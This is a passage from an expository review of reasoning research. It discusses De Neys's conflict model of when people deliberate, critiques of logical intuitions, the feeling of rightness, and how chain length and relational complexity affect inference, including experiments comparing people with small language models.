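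De Neys suggested the variant because the original formula treats a tie between two weak intuitions the same as a tie between two strong ones, and he doubts that people would spend effort on a trivial conflict. But multiplying by the strengths creates a bigger flaw, because a new problem that brings nothing to mind gets U = 0, the same as complete certainty. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would start deliberation in the second row of the table, but no threshold above zero would do so in the last three. De Neys holds that people who have no intuition must work the answer out, so the variant would need a separate rule for that case. The original formula seems right about weak ties too, since a person with two very weak answers is hardly better off than a person with one. Another of his suggestions, multiplying by how much each strength fluctuates, has the same flaw, because an absent intuition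 does not fluctuate.

De Neys offers these formulas as speculation and calls the model a working model. It does not yet cover three or more intuitions. Strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same standard deviation as strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, but only the second set has two strong intuitions in conflict, so the gap between the strongest and second-strongest intuitions may be a better measure of conflict than the standard deviation. Several commentators complained that the model ignores outside prompts, such as an instruction to think carefully, and differences between people in how readily they deliberate. De Neys agreed that it should include both.

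A more basic difficulty is that nobody can yet measure the strength of an intuition separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If people deliberate, a theorist can conclude that the strengths were close, and if they don't, that one was dominant. To support the model, researchers therefore have to show both that the second intuition exists and that making the two intuitions more equal in strength makes people deliberate more.

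### Are "logical intuitions" logical?

In *Bias and Conflict* (2012), De Neys proposed that people have automatic intuitions about logic and probability. Part of his evidence is that preventing deliberation reduces accuracy less than exclusivity implies. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), deadlines, memory load and similar obstacles reduced accuracy only from 62% to 52% on a wide range of problems with tempting wrong answers. Two-response experiments likewise suggest that most people who are right after reflection were right at first. Even people who choose the wrong tray tend to be slower and less confident than on a matched problem with 11 red marbles in the large tray, where the count and the ratio agree. Some of these effects persist under deadlines and memory load, so De Neys concludes that people register the ratio without deliberating. Stanovich and Evans, whose earlier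 work he criticizes, have since accepted that System 1 can produce correct answers.

The dispute is now about what these intuitions respond to. A person could reach the logically correct answer quickly by using a shortcut that is unrelated to logic but happens to give the same answer in most experiments. Simon Handley, whose earlier work helped make the case for logical intuitions, has become one of the main critics.

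*Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) starts from this argument: all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which becomes obvious if you replace "roses" with "humans". An experimenter would normally classify the rose version as a conflict problem, because its conclusion is believable but the argument is invalid. But if people's quick impression is that such arguments are valid, that impression fits their beliefs in the rose version and conflicts with them in the human version. People should then feel unsure about the human version, where the experimenter doesn't expect it.

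In one experiment, 94 Australian students judged 64 arguments and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On valid arguments, confidence fell from 76 to 69 when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it usually does when belief and logic conflict. On invalid arguments, confidence was instead higher when they conflicted, at 72 for believable conclusions and 66 for unbelievable ones. In a separate task with nonsense words and a seven-second limit, participants accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of them apparently had a quick impression that both kinds were valid. The response time results were less clear, with no overall difference between conflict and no-conflict problems.

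Matching is one shortcut that could produce this impression. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) illustrates it with two arguments that have the same conclusion. In the first, the cancer is cured if the tumour disappears, and the tumour disappears, so the cancer is cured. The second is the same except that the cancer progresses if the tumour disappears. Even when people judge only how believable the conclusion is, they find it more believable in the first argument, which is valid. Logic may be influencing a judgement that doesn't call for it, but matching could also explain the result, because the conclusion repeats words from the premises in the first argument and contradicts them in the second.

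To separate the two explanations, the researchers used pairs of invalid arguments in which only one conclusion matches the first premise. One such argument is "If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared." Its pair replaces "disappears" with "grows" in the first premise, so the conclusion no longer matches. A person with an intuitive grasp of logic should find the two conclusions equally believable. In an earlier experiment, Ghasemi and colleagues found that people preferred the matching one, just as they did with valid arguments.

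Evidence about probability supports De Neys better. It comes from base-rate problems, which pit a description of a person against the makeup of a group, such as a carpentry enthusiast and a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. In *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) told 45 Chinese students to judge some problems by the group sizes alone and others by their beliefs about the description alone. They scored each estimate out of 100 for how well it followed the instruction. The average was 83 when the description and group sizes agreed and 61 when they clashed, and the size of the drop did not differ reliably between the two instructions. So the group sizes influenced people who were trying to ignore them. Students also took longer to respond when the two clashed, about 7.6 seconds instead of 6.1, and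 were slightly less confident. A second experiment, with 41 students and less extreme proportions such as 700 to 300, found a smaller drop in scores, from 67 to 57.

Those results show that people find it hard to ignore the group sizes, but participants may have deliberated before using them. They saw each part of the problem for two seconds and then took several more seconds to answer, with no deadline or memory load. Comparing 995 with 5 is also easy, so we can infer little from their success about problems in which the right answer depends on the structure of an argument.

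De Neys accepts that fast and slow routes to an answer can differ. He expects some overlap, since people who have practised a rule for years should have picked up more than an accidental cue. But he calls this an open question and concedes that there is little direct evidence that practice creates these intuitions.

The shortcuts may not matter much for the switch problem. The formula for U contains nothing about logic, so a conflict between belief and matching could start deliberation as well as a conflict between belief and a real grasp of validity. But the shortcuts weaken the idea that people tend to feel unsure when they are wrong. On the rose argument, two mistaken signals favor the same answer, and people make the error with confidence. If the critics are right, conflict between intuitions can explain why people start to deliberate on many problems, but it doesn't reliably warn them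 of their errors.

### Varying the conflict directly

Most of this evidence comes from comparing problems with a trap to problems without one. The model predicts, more specifically, that people should deliberate more as two intuitions become more equal. In the most direct test, *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation*, 263 people judged probabilities in six versions of the base-rate problem. Usually the description fits one group, and the only conflict is between the description and the group sizes. Here some descriptions suggested both groups, which added a second conflict within the description itself. The experimenters also varied which of the two impressions the group sizes supported.

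With more conflict, people relied more on the group sizes, were less confident and took longer. All three results fit De Neys's model, but the greater reliance on group sizes is weaker evidence for it. People should rely more on the group sizes when a description is ambiguous, and they can do so without thinking harder, by giving the description less weight. With 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, the odds that a person is a lawyer are 199 to 1 before any description. A description 20 times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer cuts those odds to about 10 to 1, while one that fits both equally leaves them at 199 to 1.

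The drop in confidence supports the claim that closely matched intuitions make people unsure. The experiment's evidence that being unsure makes them deliberate is the longer response times, but a description that supports both answers may just take longer to interpret. A memory load could help separate these explanations, since extra deliberation should be less useful when working memory is busy.

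*Rise and fall of conflicting intuitions during reasoning* (2017) reports an earlier attempt to make one intuition stronger by changing the order in which people received the pieces of a problem. The order had opposite effects on people's first and final answers. The researchers concluded that an intuition grows, peaks and decays, so the stronger of two intuitions at one moment may be the weaker a little later. De Neys built this idea into his model. The idea is plausible, but it was proposed to explain results already known. It also makes the model harder to refute, because a theorist who can choose the timing as well as the strengths of intuitions can fit most results.

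### The feeling of rightness

Thompson's account starts from the confidence that accompanies a first answer, which she calls the feeling of rightness. It differs from Reder's feeling of knowing, which comes before any answer and affects whether people search memory. In 2011 Thompson and colleagues introduced a version of the two-response method in which people rate how right their first answer feels before they reconsider it. The less right it feels, the longer they tend to spend on the second attempt and the more often they change their answer. Newman and Thompson (2023) complain in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring* that De Neys overlooked this work and the larger theory of metareasoning that Thompson developed with Rakefet Ackerman.

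De Neys replies that the feeling of rightness plays the same role as his U, and that the interesting question is what causes it. A popular answer is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. He objects that a theory must still explain why the wrong answer to a trick question would come to mind less easily than the answer to an ordinary one. He thinks only interference from a second intuition can explain this.

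This is a good objection for the bat-and-ball problem, where 10 cents comes easily to almost everybody, but it is weaker as a general argument. In De Neys's own model, a single answer with a strength of 0.2 produces an uncertainty of 0.8, even without a competing answer. People could therefore sense that a weak answer needs checking even if they had no intuition of the correct one. Exclusivity is a problem only when a wrong answer comes to mind strongly, as reasoning researchers intend when they design their problems. Outside the laboratory, many of the answers that people should check may be weak ones.

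The two sides also disagree about how many signals there are. Newman and Thompson distinguish a feeling of rightness from feelings of wrongness and of error. De Neys doubts that these require separate mechanisms. He suggests that someone who knows that the capital of Australia is not Sydney but can't remember what it is has only a weak intuition for Sydney, and so a high level of uncertainty. That seems doubtful, because Sydney may come to mind very strongly in someone who knows it is wrong. The model uses one number for both how readily an answer comes to mind and how strongly a person believes it, although these are different things.

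The feeling of rightness is not a dependable guide either. Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023) argue in *We know what stops you from thinking forever* that it is one of many judgements that combine cues of uneven quality, including how believable a conclusion is, how much time is available and whether people think the subject is beyond them. They also object that if deliberation continues as long as uncertainty stays above the threshold, as De Neys proposes, a person who can't resolve a problem should never stop. Ackerman's own model avoids this because people require less confidence as time passes, until they settle for an answer or admit that they don't know. De Neys had acknowledged that a model must account for the time and effort that thinking takes, and in his reply he names hers as a promising way to do so.

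They also point out that adults know more shortcuts than children, so De Neys's model seems to predict that adults will face more conflicts and think longer. The model probably avoids this problem, because practice should also make one answer dominate, and shortcuts that all favour the same strong answer don't conflict.

### Hard-to-read text

If people deliberate more when thinking feels difficult, making a problem harder to read might make them more careful. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that Princeton students made fewer mistakes on the Cognitive Reflection Test when they read it in a faint, hard-to-read typeface. The result became well known, partly because it suggested an easy way to improve people's reasoning.

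The claim that a hard-to-read typeface helps people solve problems did not hold up. In 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment, which had only 40 participants, with 16 attempts to repeat it. The typeface slowed people down slightly but had no effect on how many problems they solved. Thompson's group had found something similar in 2013, when how easily people could read a problem had no effect on how right their answer felt. Answers that came to mind quickly did feel right, and people spent less time reconsidering them.

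The failure is evidence against the idea that any kind of difficulty prompts reflection, but only weak evidence against Thompson's theory or De Neys's. Blurry print doesn't make 10 cents less intuitive or 5 cents more so. A reader who struggles with the letters can easily blame the print, and has no reason to doubt the answer.

### Doubt as an unpleasant emotion

Doubt is unpleasant, and Cortial, Prado and Caparos argue in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning* that theories of reasoning have neglected this. They argue that the feelings of rightness, error and uncertainty in those theories are emotional, and that people deliberate partly to escape the discomfort of doubt. Petrova (2026), in *Why thinking hard feels bad*, describes two experiments testing the idea.

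In one study, hundreds of people had ten seconds to judge each syllogism in a series, then rated whether they felt blocked or confused and whether thinking about it was unpleasant. They made more errors and reported more doubt when logic and belief conflicted. In another study, participants had under three seconds to give a first answer, rated their doubt and how calm or restless they felt, and then saw the same problem again with unlimited time. The more doubt they reported, the longer they thought, the more often they changed their answer, and the more they said they had reflected. They tended to reconsider briefly and keep their answer when their doubt was mild, and to think longer and change it when their doubt was strong.

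These results fit the emotional theory, but they would also be expected if people noticed that they were unsure and disliked it. Feeling confused is a sign of uncertainty as much as an emotion, so the ratings can't separate the two. Asking people to rate their doubt before a second attempt may also prompt them to deliberate. De Neys, replying to earlier versions of the idea in commentaries on his article, argued that uncertainty can upset people but doesn't have to upset them to make them think. To settle this, researchers would need to reduce the unpleasantness without reducing the uncertainty and see whether people stopped deliberating.

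Petrova's example of a conflict problem is "primates have legs and humans have legs, so humans are primates", which has the same invalid form as the argument about roses. Kosourikhina and Handley found that people were more confident about conflict problems of this kind, so the average increase in doubt may come mostly from valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

### A switch or a higher bar

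Some critics accept that conflict makes people think for longer but doubt that it switches on a second system. Braem, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide*, prefer evidence accumulation models, in which support for each option builds up noisily until one option reaches a boundary and the person chooses it. For example, someone may usually fly but want to travel in a greener way. Habit quickly builds support for the plane, while the goal builds support for the train more slowly. With a low boundary, the person chooses the plane before the goal has much influence. If conflict between the two raises the boundary, support for the train has time to catch up. The person has deliberated, in a sense, without starting a second system. People can learn from experience how far to raise the boundary and how much uncertainty should raise it.

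*Intuitive and deliberate decisions* likewise defends a single-process model for both kinds of decision. In the underlying theory, an automatic process constantly looks for the most coherent interpretation of the available information, and deliberation mainly changes the information it uses.

De Neys is not troubled by this criticism, because he doesn't insist that intuition and deliberation differ in kind. Even if both come from a single process, he says, people still have to know when to deliberate more. The experiment with 263 people can't distinguish the two views, since both predict that people will take longer and be less confident when the options are evenly matched.

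A higher boundary explains deliberation best when the right answer is already among the options and only needs time to gather enough support. It is less convincing for 17 × 24, because most people have no initial support for 408 that would grow if they waited. They have to work it out in steps. Braem and colleagues acknowledge that people may divide a problem into several smaller decisions. If so, how much thinking a question needs also depends on the number of those decisions and how much a person must keep in mind to make each one.

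## How many steps, and how many things to relate at once

A question can take a lot of thought because it has many steps, or because one of its steps involves many things at once. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each is easy because the person only has to remember a running total. It is much harder to work out what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. The day before yesterday was two days ago, so five days after it is three days from now. If that is a Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. The sums are trivial, but people first have to work out how the phrases fit together, and they struggle with that. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, use both examples to distinguish the length of a problem from the load of its hardest step.

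Psychologists and computer scientists measure a problem's length by the number of facts or inferences that must be chained together to answer it, and they call a problem that needs two or more multi-hop. Relational complexity is the number of variables a person must relate to one another in a single step. Long problems are often relationally complex too, so the two are easy to confuse. Either could trigger deliberation, or could only affect how long people deliberate and how often they make mistakes.

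### Following links between facts

The classic experiments on chains of facts grew out of a computer program. Ross Quillian, a computer scientist who wanted a program to understand language, saved space by recording each fact only at the most general level where it holds. Such a network stores "can fly" with "bird" and "can eat" with "animal". To find out whether a robin can eat, the program must go from "robin" to "bird" to "animal". The network stores exceptions with the specific animal, so "cannot fly" goes with "ostrich".

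The psychologist Alan Collins wondered whether human memory works the same way, and in 1969 he and Quillian timed people deciding whether simple sentences were true. Baylor University's student laboratory text *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* reports that people took about 75 milliseconds longer for each level they had to climb. They were quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a robin is an animal.

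A step that takes 75 milliseconds is hardly deliberation. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) notes that people often answer simple memory questions in under a second and cannot break the experience into parts. But when asked whether Count Dracula would avoid the Arctic Circle in summer, they probably make several inferences, which they can describe afterwards. So even if Collins and Quillian were right that people answer questions about robins in steps, people can follow a short chain without deliberating.

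Anderson also showed that an answer can be slow without involving extra steps. He had people memorize sentences that placed, for example, a doctor in the bank and a lawyer in both the church and the park. The more facts they had learned about a person or a place, the longer they took to recognize any one of those facts, although each was a single stored fact. Anderson's explanation, like the SAC model's account of the arithmetic experiments, is that each concept has a limited amount of activation to divide among its links.

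Statements about robins and birds are also awkward test material, because researchers don't know which facts each participant has memorized. A child who has heard that penguins are birds doesn't need to infer it. Other psychologists proposed that people compare features instead of climbing a hierarchy, judging that an Airedale is an animal because it moves, breathes and reproduces. If so, people could find it easier to agree that a penguin is an animal than that it is a bird, since penguins are unusual birds.

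In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic avoided these problems by teaching people invented hierarchies. In their first experiment, participants studied coloured rectangles whose features formed a hidden hierarchy. For example, all the brown ones might be large. In the second, they learned nested categories of made-up bugs. In the third, 20 students studied a tree diagram of nonsense names until they could redraw it from memory. None of the experiments produced the pattern Collins and Quillian's theory predicts. In the third, people confirmed the most distant relations over a second faster than the others.

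The predicted pattern appeared only in the fourth experiment, in which 22 students memorized 16 separate sentences such as "All PIMs are BOTs" and never saw the whole tree. They took 3.3 seconds to confirm a sentence they had memorized, 5.3 seconds when they had to combine two sentences, and 6.9 seconds for three. Accuracy was 87%, 67% and 69%, respectively. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people can chain links stored in memory but find it difficult and avoid it whenever possible.

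The students probably started chaining because they could not remember a sentence that answered the question. The number of links affected how long they took, but it is unlikely to have prompted them to start. A person who has memorized only separate sentences can't tell how long the chain is without following it, which is the switch problem again. It is easier to notice that you don't remember an answer.

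### Learned and unlearned orderings

Experiments on transitive inference show more clearly that the same logical chain can require many steps or none. Suppose that Max is shorter than Leo but taller than Owen, and that Zoe is shorter than Owen. To find out whether Leo is taller than Zoe, most people have to put the four in order, from Leo to Max to Owen to Zoe. But nobody has to reason like this to know that windmills are larger than toasters, although they have probably never compared the two.

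After people learn that A is older than B, B older than C, and so on, they compare A with D faster and more accurately than A with B. von Hecker et al. (2023), in *Mental representation of equivalence and order*, describe this advantage for distant items over neighbours, called the symbolic distance effect, as one of the most often replicated in experimental psychology. Chaining would make A and D harder to compare, since they are three links apart. A common explanation is that people remember roughly where each item falls on a scale, and positions far apart are harder to confuse.

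Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, produced both patterns in the same 40 people. Each person learned one ordering of seven items through practice with feedback. The researchers then tested them on the learned items with no useful information on the screen, and on new items with the relations between neighbours displayed. For the learned items, accuracy rose with distance and response times did not change significantly (p = .442). For the new items, accuracy fell with distance and response times rose steeply.

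The researchers use "geometric inference" for reading an answer from a learned ordering and "algebraic inference" for working through displayed relations. Reasoning may not account for all the extra time people took on distant new items, because they also had to find more of the relevant relations on the screen. But the main result doesn't depend on exactly how long a step takes. Greater logical distance between two items slowed responses when the ordering was new and sped them up when people had learned it, so we can't count the steps a question takes without knowing what the person remembers.

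### The five lights experiment

None of these experiments put people under much time pressure. If chaining requires deliberation and a deadline prevents deliberation, people in a hurry should guess instead of chaining. Ben Prystawski and Noah Goodman expected this result when they designed the experiment in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (2025).

Participants learned about a machine with five lights connected in a row. Each pair of neighbouring lights either always matched (both on or both off) or always differed. A diagram of the row stayed on the screen, but it did not show which neighbours matched. Participants learned this by seeing one light and predicting the one next to it, with feedback after each answer. They continued in blocks of 16 trials until they got at least 15 right in each of two consecutive blocks.

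They then answered 40 questions, predicting each of the five lights from each of the other four, in each of two possible states. To predict the third light from the first, for example, they could work out the second and then use that. Half had five seconds per question, and late answers counted as wrong. The other half had no time limit. The researchers recruited 184 people online and analysed data from 162, 81 in each group, after losing some data to technical problems and excluding people who, for example, took notes.

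Without a time limit, people took 1.72 seconds longer on average to answer questions about lights they had not seen together in training. They also made more errors on these questions, and still more when the lights were three or four places apart than when they were two apart. There was weaker evidence that each further step takes more time. People took about 0.67 seconds longer to answer when the lights were three or four places apart than when they were two apart, but this difference was not statistically significant.

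The time limit reduced accuracy at every distance, even for the neighbours that people had just learned. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the loss was slightly larger for neighbours than for more distant lights, perhaps because accuracy on distant lights was already closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Prystawski and Goodman concluded that people in a hurry still worked through the chain but made more mistakes at each step.

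They described this with a simple model in which a person makes a mistake at each step with probability p. A light has only two states, so a second mistake cancels the first, and the final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. Over two steps, the person is right if they make no mistakes or two, which has probability (1 − p)² + p². If p is 0.1, that is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

Longer chains have more cases to add up, but there is a shortcut. Let E be the probability of an even number of mistakes in n steps and O the probability of an odd number. One of the two must happen, so E + O = 1. If we expand ((1 − p) − p)ⁿ, we get the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n mistakes, with a minus sign in front of each odd case. So E − O = (1 − 2p)ⁿ. Adding the two equations and halving the result gives

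E = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2

The table compares one careful reasoner and one hasty one with a person who knows the neighbouring pairs but guesses on everything else.

| Steps | Careful (p = 0.1) | Hasty (p = 0.2) | Guesses beyond one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Haste lowers the second reasoner's score by 10 to 15 percentage points at every distance. The person who guesses scores as well as before on neighbours but much worse at all other distances. The participants' results looked more like the gradual decline.

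That doesn't prove that they completed every chain. If someone reasons perfectly but has time to finish only a fraction q of the questions and guesses on the rest, they get q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2 of them right, which is the same formula with q in place of (1 − 2p)ⁿ. A person who finishes 41% of four-step chains and guesses on the rest will be right 70% of the time, the same as a person who always finishes but makes a mistake on one step in ten. Prystawski and Goodman acknowledge that careful reasoning cut short by the deadline might also explain their results. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations, though the times of individual answers might help.

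The five-second limit was also fairly generous, since people without a limit took a median of 3.5 seconds. It still sped people up, to a median of 2.5 seconds, but a one-second limit might have stopped the chaining altogether. It is also unclear why the hurried group did worse on neighbours, since anyone with time for three hasty steps has time for one careful step. The researchers suggest that deciding how careful to be on each question may take more effort than it saves.

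### Reading a model's answer early

Prystawski and Goodman trained small language models on the same task to show how a mind or machine could take quick but unreliable steps. They trained five models for each of the four ways they had wired the lights. The models had eight layers and learned only from pairs of neighbouring lights, written as letters with 1 for on and 0 for off. Training stopped when the average probability the models gave to the correct answer passed 90%.

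The researchers took predictions from layers 2, 4 and 6 as well as from the last layer. Stopping at an earlier layer gave the model less computation for each step, as a stand-in for having less time to think. To get from the first light to the fourth, the model predicted the second, then the third from the second, then the fourth from the third. Earlier layers generally made more errors per step, and accuracy fell steadily with distance. Layer 6's results resembled those of people without a time limit, and layer 4's resembled those of people with one.

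The resemblance was weaker for individual chains, in some of which layer 6 did as well as layer 8 or better. More importantly, the researchers made the models visit every light along the way, so the models could not skip the chain as a hurried person might. The simulation shows that less computation at each step can produce the human pattern, but not that people's errors have the same cause. Whether language models follow such chains internally, without writing out the steps, is a separate question.

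The lights task had no tempting wrong answer. Participants could see from the diagram that they had to go through the lights in between, and the instructions had told them how the lights worked, so they had already been prompted to reason before distance made any difference. As in Murphy and colleagues' last experiment, more steps made reasoning slower or less accurate, but neither experiment shows that more steps made people start reasoning.

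### Relating several variables at once

Every step in the lights task is about equally complex, however long the chain. At each step, a person combines the state of one light with the rule connecting it to the next light to work out the next light's state. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, studied what happens when individual steps get more complex. Halford and his co-authors define the complexity of a mental process as the number of interacting variables a person must represent at the same time to carry it out. A task's complexity is that of its hardest step, assuming the person uses the least demanding method available.

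"A horse is bigger than a mouse" relates two things. "3 + 2 = 5" relates three, because any two of the numbers determine the third. The proportion 2/4 = 3/6 relates four. A problem can mention many things without being complex in this sense, because a person may be able to deal with them in pairs.

Halford and colleagues test whether things must be related all at once by splitting a set of facts into smaller relations and checking whether these can be recombined into the original set. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Each fact has three parts, but the game determines the place, so a person can remember two separate lists, one of who played what and one of where each game was played. If Mark also played soccer at the school, recombining the lists would produce a false fact, that John played soccer at the school. Splitting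 the facts in other ways also produces false ones, so a person has to relate person, game and place together to remember the facts correctly.

Transitive inference fails the same test, which makes it a three-variable problem even though "taller than" relates only two people. In 1986 Murray Maybery, John Bain and Halford checked whether combining the premises is especially demanding. Participants read one premise, such as "Tom is smarter than John", then a second, and then judged whether a third statement was consistent with them. Occasionally a tone sounded and they had to say "beep", which people do more slowly when their minds are busy. They were slowest while reading the second premise, when they had to combine it with the first. They showed no such delay in a closely matched task where they could check each premise separately. Sentences with negatives, such as "John is not as tall as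 Tom", imposed less load than combining the premises, although earlier theories had blamed negatives for much of the difficulty.

### A limit of about four

Halford and colleagues proposed that adults can relate about four variables in one step. They based this partly on memory experiments suggesting that people can keep around four separate items active at once, fewer than the seven that the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a later review, puts the limit of central memory at three to five meaningful items for young adults.

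*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) provides more direct evidence, using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on others. A cake might sell better when it is fresh, but only if it is also iced. People must consider all the factors together to understand an interaction, so the problem is hard to break into easier parts. According to a press summary, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), 30 academics who were used to reading such data completed sentences describing interactions in graphs. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. They also grew less confident, and some complained that they kept losing track of information.

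The limit of four depends partly on how you count variables. In their earlier article, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable too, so a three-way interaction relates four variables and a four-way interaction relates five. Each extra factor also at least doubles the number of combinations a graph has to show, so the harder problems probably gave participants more to read. It is safer to conclude that performance drops quickly around four or five variables than that the limit is exactly four.

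Sentences provide a neater comparison because a writer can state the same facts with or without forcing the reader to relate them all at once. Most English speakers find "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" almost impossible to follow. They must work out who saw whom, who met whom and who slept, filling all five roles at once. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" contains the same three facts, but the reader can fill the roles for one or two verbs at a time. In 1994 Glenda Andrews and Halford asked people to rate such sentences, and the raters called only those with four or five roles incomprehensible. Sentences with five roles received 88% of these judgements, and 96% of those went to sentences with one clause inside another.

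Halford and colleagues explain the low limit with a neural network model that represents each variable as a string of n numbers and needs n^(k+1) units to relate k variables. With n at 16, relating two variables takes 4,096 units, relating three takes 65,536, and relating four takes about a million. Two separate two-variable relations take only 8,192 units, so splitting a problem greatly reduces the number needed. The model also suggests that the limit should be soft, because a network for four-variable relations could still tell stored facts from false ones after losing nearly 94% of its units. But that result also weakens the explanation, since the network may not need so many units in the first place.

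In a commentary printed with the original article, Heath and Hayes (1998) also questioned whether the evidence was representative and how clearly anyone can separate what people do at once from what they do in sequence. The theory depends on this distinction. If people fail on a problem with four variables, a supporter can say that they had to relate all four at once, and if they succeed on one with six, that they found a way to split the problem. Halford and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring researchers to establish how people do a task before estimating its complexity. Comparisons such as the one between the two sentences also help, because the difference is clear in advance.

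### Chunking and splitting

People do deal with problems that involve far more than four variables, and Halford and colleagues describe two ways they do it. Segmentation breaks a problem into steps simple enough to handle one at a time, as in adding long numbers column by column. Conceptual chunking combines several variables into one. A driver reading the speedometer treats speed as a single quantity, although it relates distance and time. Physicists use speed to define acceleration and acceleration to define force, so they never have to relate all the original variables at once.

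When people treat several variables as one chunk, they can't use the relations among those variables. A driver who thinks of speed as a single speedometer reading has to unpack it into distance and time again to work out how it would change if the same trip took half as long. Chunking also takes experience, which is why Halford, Baker and colleagues gave their academics unfamiliar problems.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle combines both methods. The player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before moving the largest of three discs to the last peg, the player must move the middle one out of the way, and before that, the smallest. A plan that covers all this at once has six roles to fill: three discs and a destination for each. Someone who treats the two smaller discs as one pile has only four: the large disc,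 the pile and a destination for each. They can then plan how to move the pile as a separate problem. Solving the puzzle takes at least seven moves, but only some require this kind of planning, so the number of moves is a poor guide to the load at any moment.

Segmentation can be hard to start. The question about Friday contains only a few easy sums, but one has to understand how the phrases relate to see which sum to do first. Halford and colleagues observe that people feel the load most while planning how to split such a problem. If they can't grasp enough of its structure to make a plan, someone has to teach them a procedure. Most people learn long multiplication this way, and can then do 17 × 24 without working out why the steps are in that order.

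Complexity could trigger deliberation indirectly, by making people lose track and feel unsure, as the academics did. Valerie Thompson argues that low confidence in a first answer makes people reconsider it. But the academics had set out to solve a hard problem and were already deliberating when their confidence fell. The other participants in Halford's experiments also knew what they had to work out, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether complexity makes people start deliberating.

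It may also have the opposite effect. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients with brain damage, describes the principle that people use the least complex representation that will do the job. If they choose one that is too simple, they may answer an easier question without noticing. The marble trays are a likely example. Comparing 1 in 10 with 9 in 100 means relating four numbers, while comparing one red marble with nine means relating only two. People who choose the large tray may be ignoring the total number of marbles in each tray. Someone who has practised fractions can turn each pair into a percentage and compare 10% with 9%, which also relates only two numbers but gives the right answer. So a person can find the complex version of a problem too demanding, never attempt it, and feel no need to think longer.

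### How practice turns a chain into one step

Practice can remove steps as well as variables. Suppose the first of the five lights always matches the second, and the second always differs from the third. A person asked about the first and third lights has to go through the second. If the question keeps coming up, the person may eventually remember that the first and third always differ. Prystawski and Goodman asked each test question only once, so their participants had little chance to do this. Logan's instance theory would predict this shift to memory, and people in the arithmetic experiments came to recall the answer to 23 × 27 in the same way.

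The number of steps a question takes can depend on the person. Murphy and colleagues give the example of whether killer whales breathe air. Someone who works with killer whales probably remembers that they do, while most of us would infer it from their being mammals. Someone who at first infers the answer may later remember it without having tried to memorize it.

Russin and colleagues' results on a learned ordering suggest that people can also avoid chaining without storing every answer. Participants found distant pairs easier than neighbouring ones, which should not have happened if they had memorized which item comes first in each of the 21 possible pairs. This suggests that they had learned roughly where each of the seven items belonged, and seven positions are enough to answer all 21 questions. People can also use such knowledge to answer questions they have never met before, such as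 whether a windmill is larger than a toaster.

How people encounter facts also affects whether they connect them in memory. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Human Processing of Knowledge from Texts*, found that readers were more likely to connect two related facts, and then reasoned better from them, when the facts appeared close together and in similar words. In another of their studies, people who had tried to memorize two texts drew more accurate conclusions than people who could look back at the texts during the test. Notes that reminded readers of an earlier related fact helped most, even more than notes that also stated the conclusion.

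More practice can also speed up recall of the separate links. Anderson had people recognize the same sentences five days a week for five weeks. He reports that the delay caused by knowing several facts about the same person or thing shrinks as people keep practicing facts they already know. A person who recalls each link more quickly can get through a chain sooner, even if they have never stored its conclusion.

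However, storing only the conclusion can leave a person with an outdated answer. If someone rewired the second and third lights so that they matched, a person who went through the chain would use the new rule and get the right answer, while a person who relied on memory would still say that the first and third lights differ. The question would still look familiar, so the feeling of knowing would encourage them to trust the old answer.

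## When a conclusion must be proved or justified

Someone who remembers that the first and third lights always differ can say so at once, but to prove it they have to go back through the second light. Asking for proof might therefore make people deliberate when a plain question would not. Or it might only make people reject answers they would otherwise have accepted.

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and inductively strong if its premises make the conclusion likely. Heit's *What Is Induction and Why Study It?* gives examples. "All mammals have hearts, so dogs have hearts" is valid. "Dogs have hearts, so all mammals have hearts" is invalid but fairly strong. "Lemons have seeds, so all mammals have hearts" is invalid and very weak. Heit points out that the type of argument doesn't show how a person is reasoning about it, because people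 can judge any argument by either standard. Experimenters can therefore keep the arguments the same and change only the standard.

### The same arguments, judged by two standards

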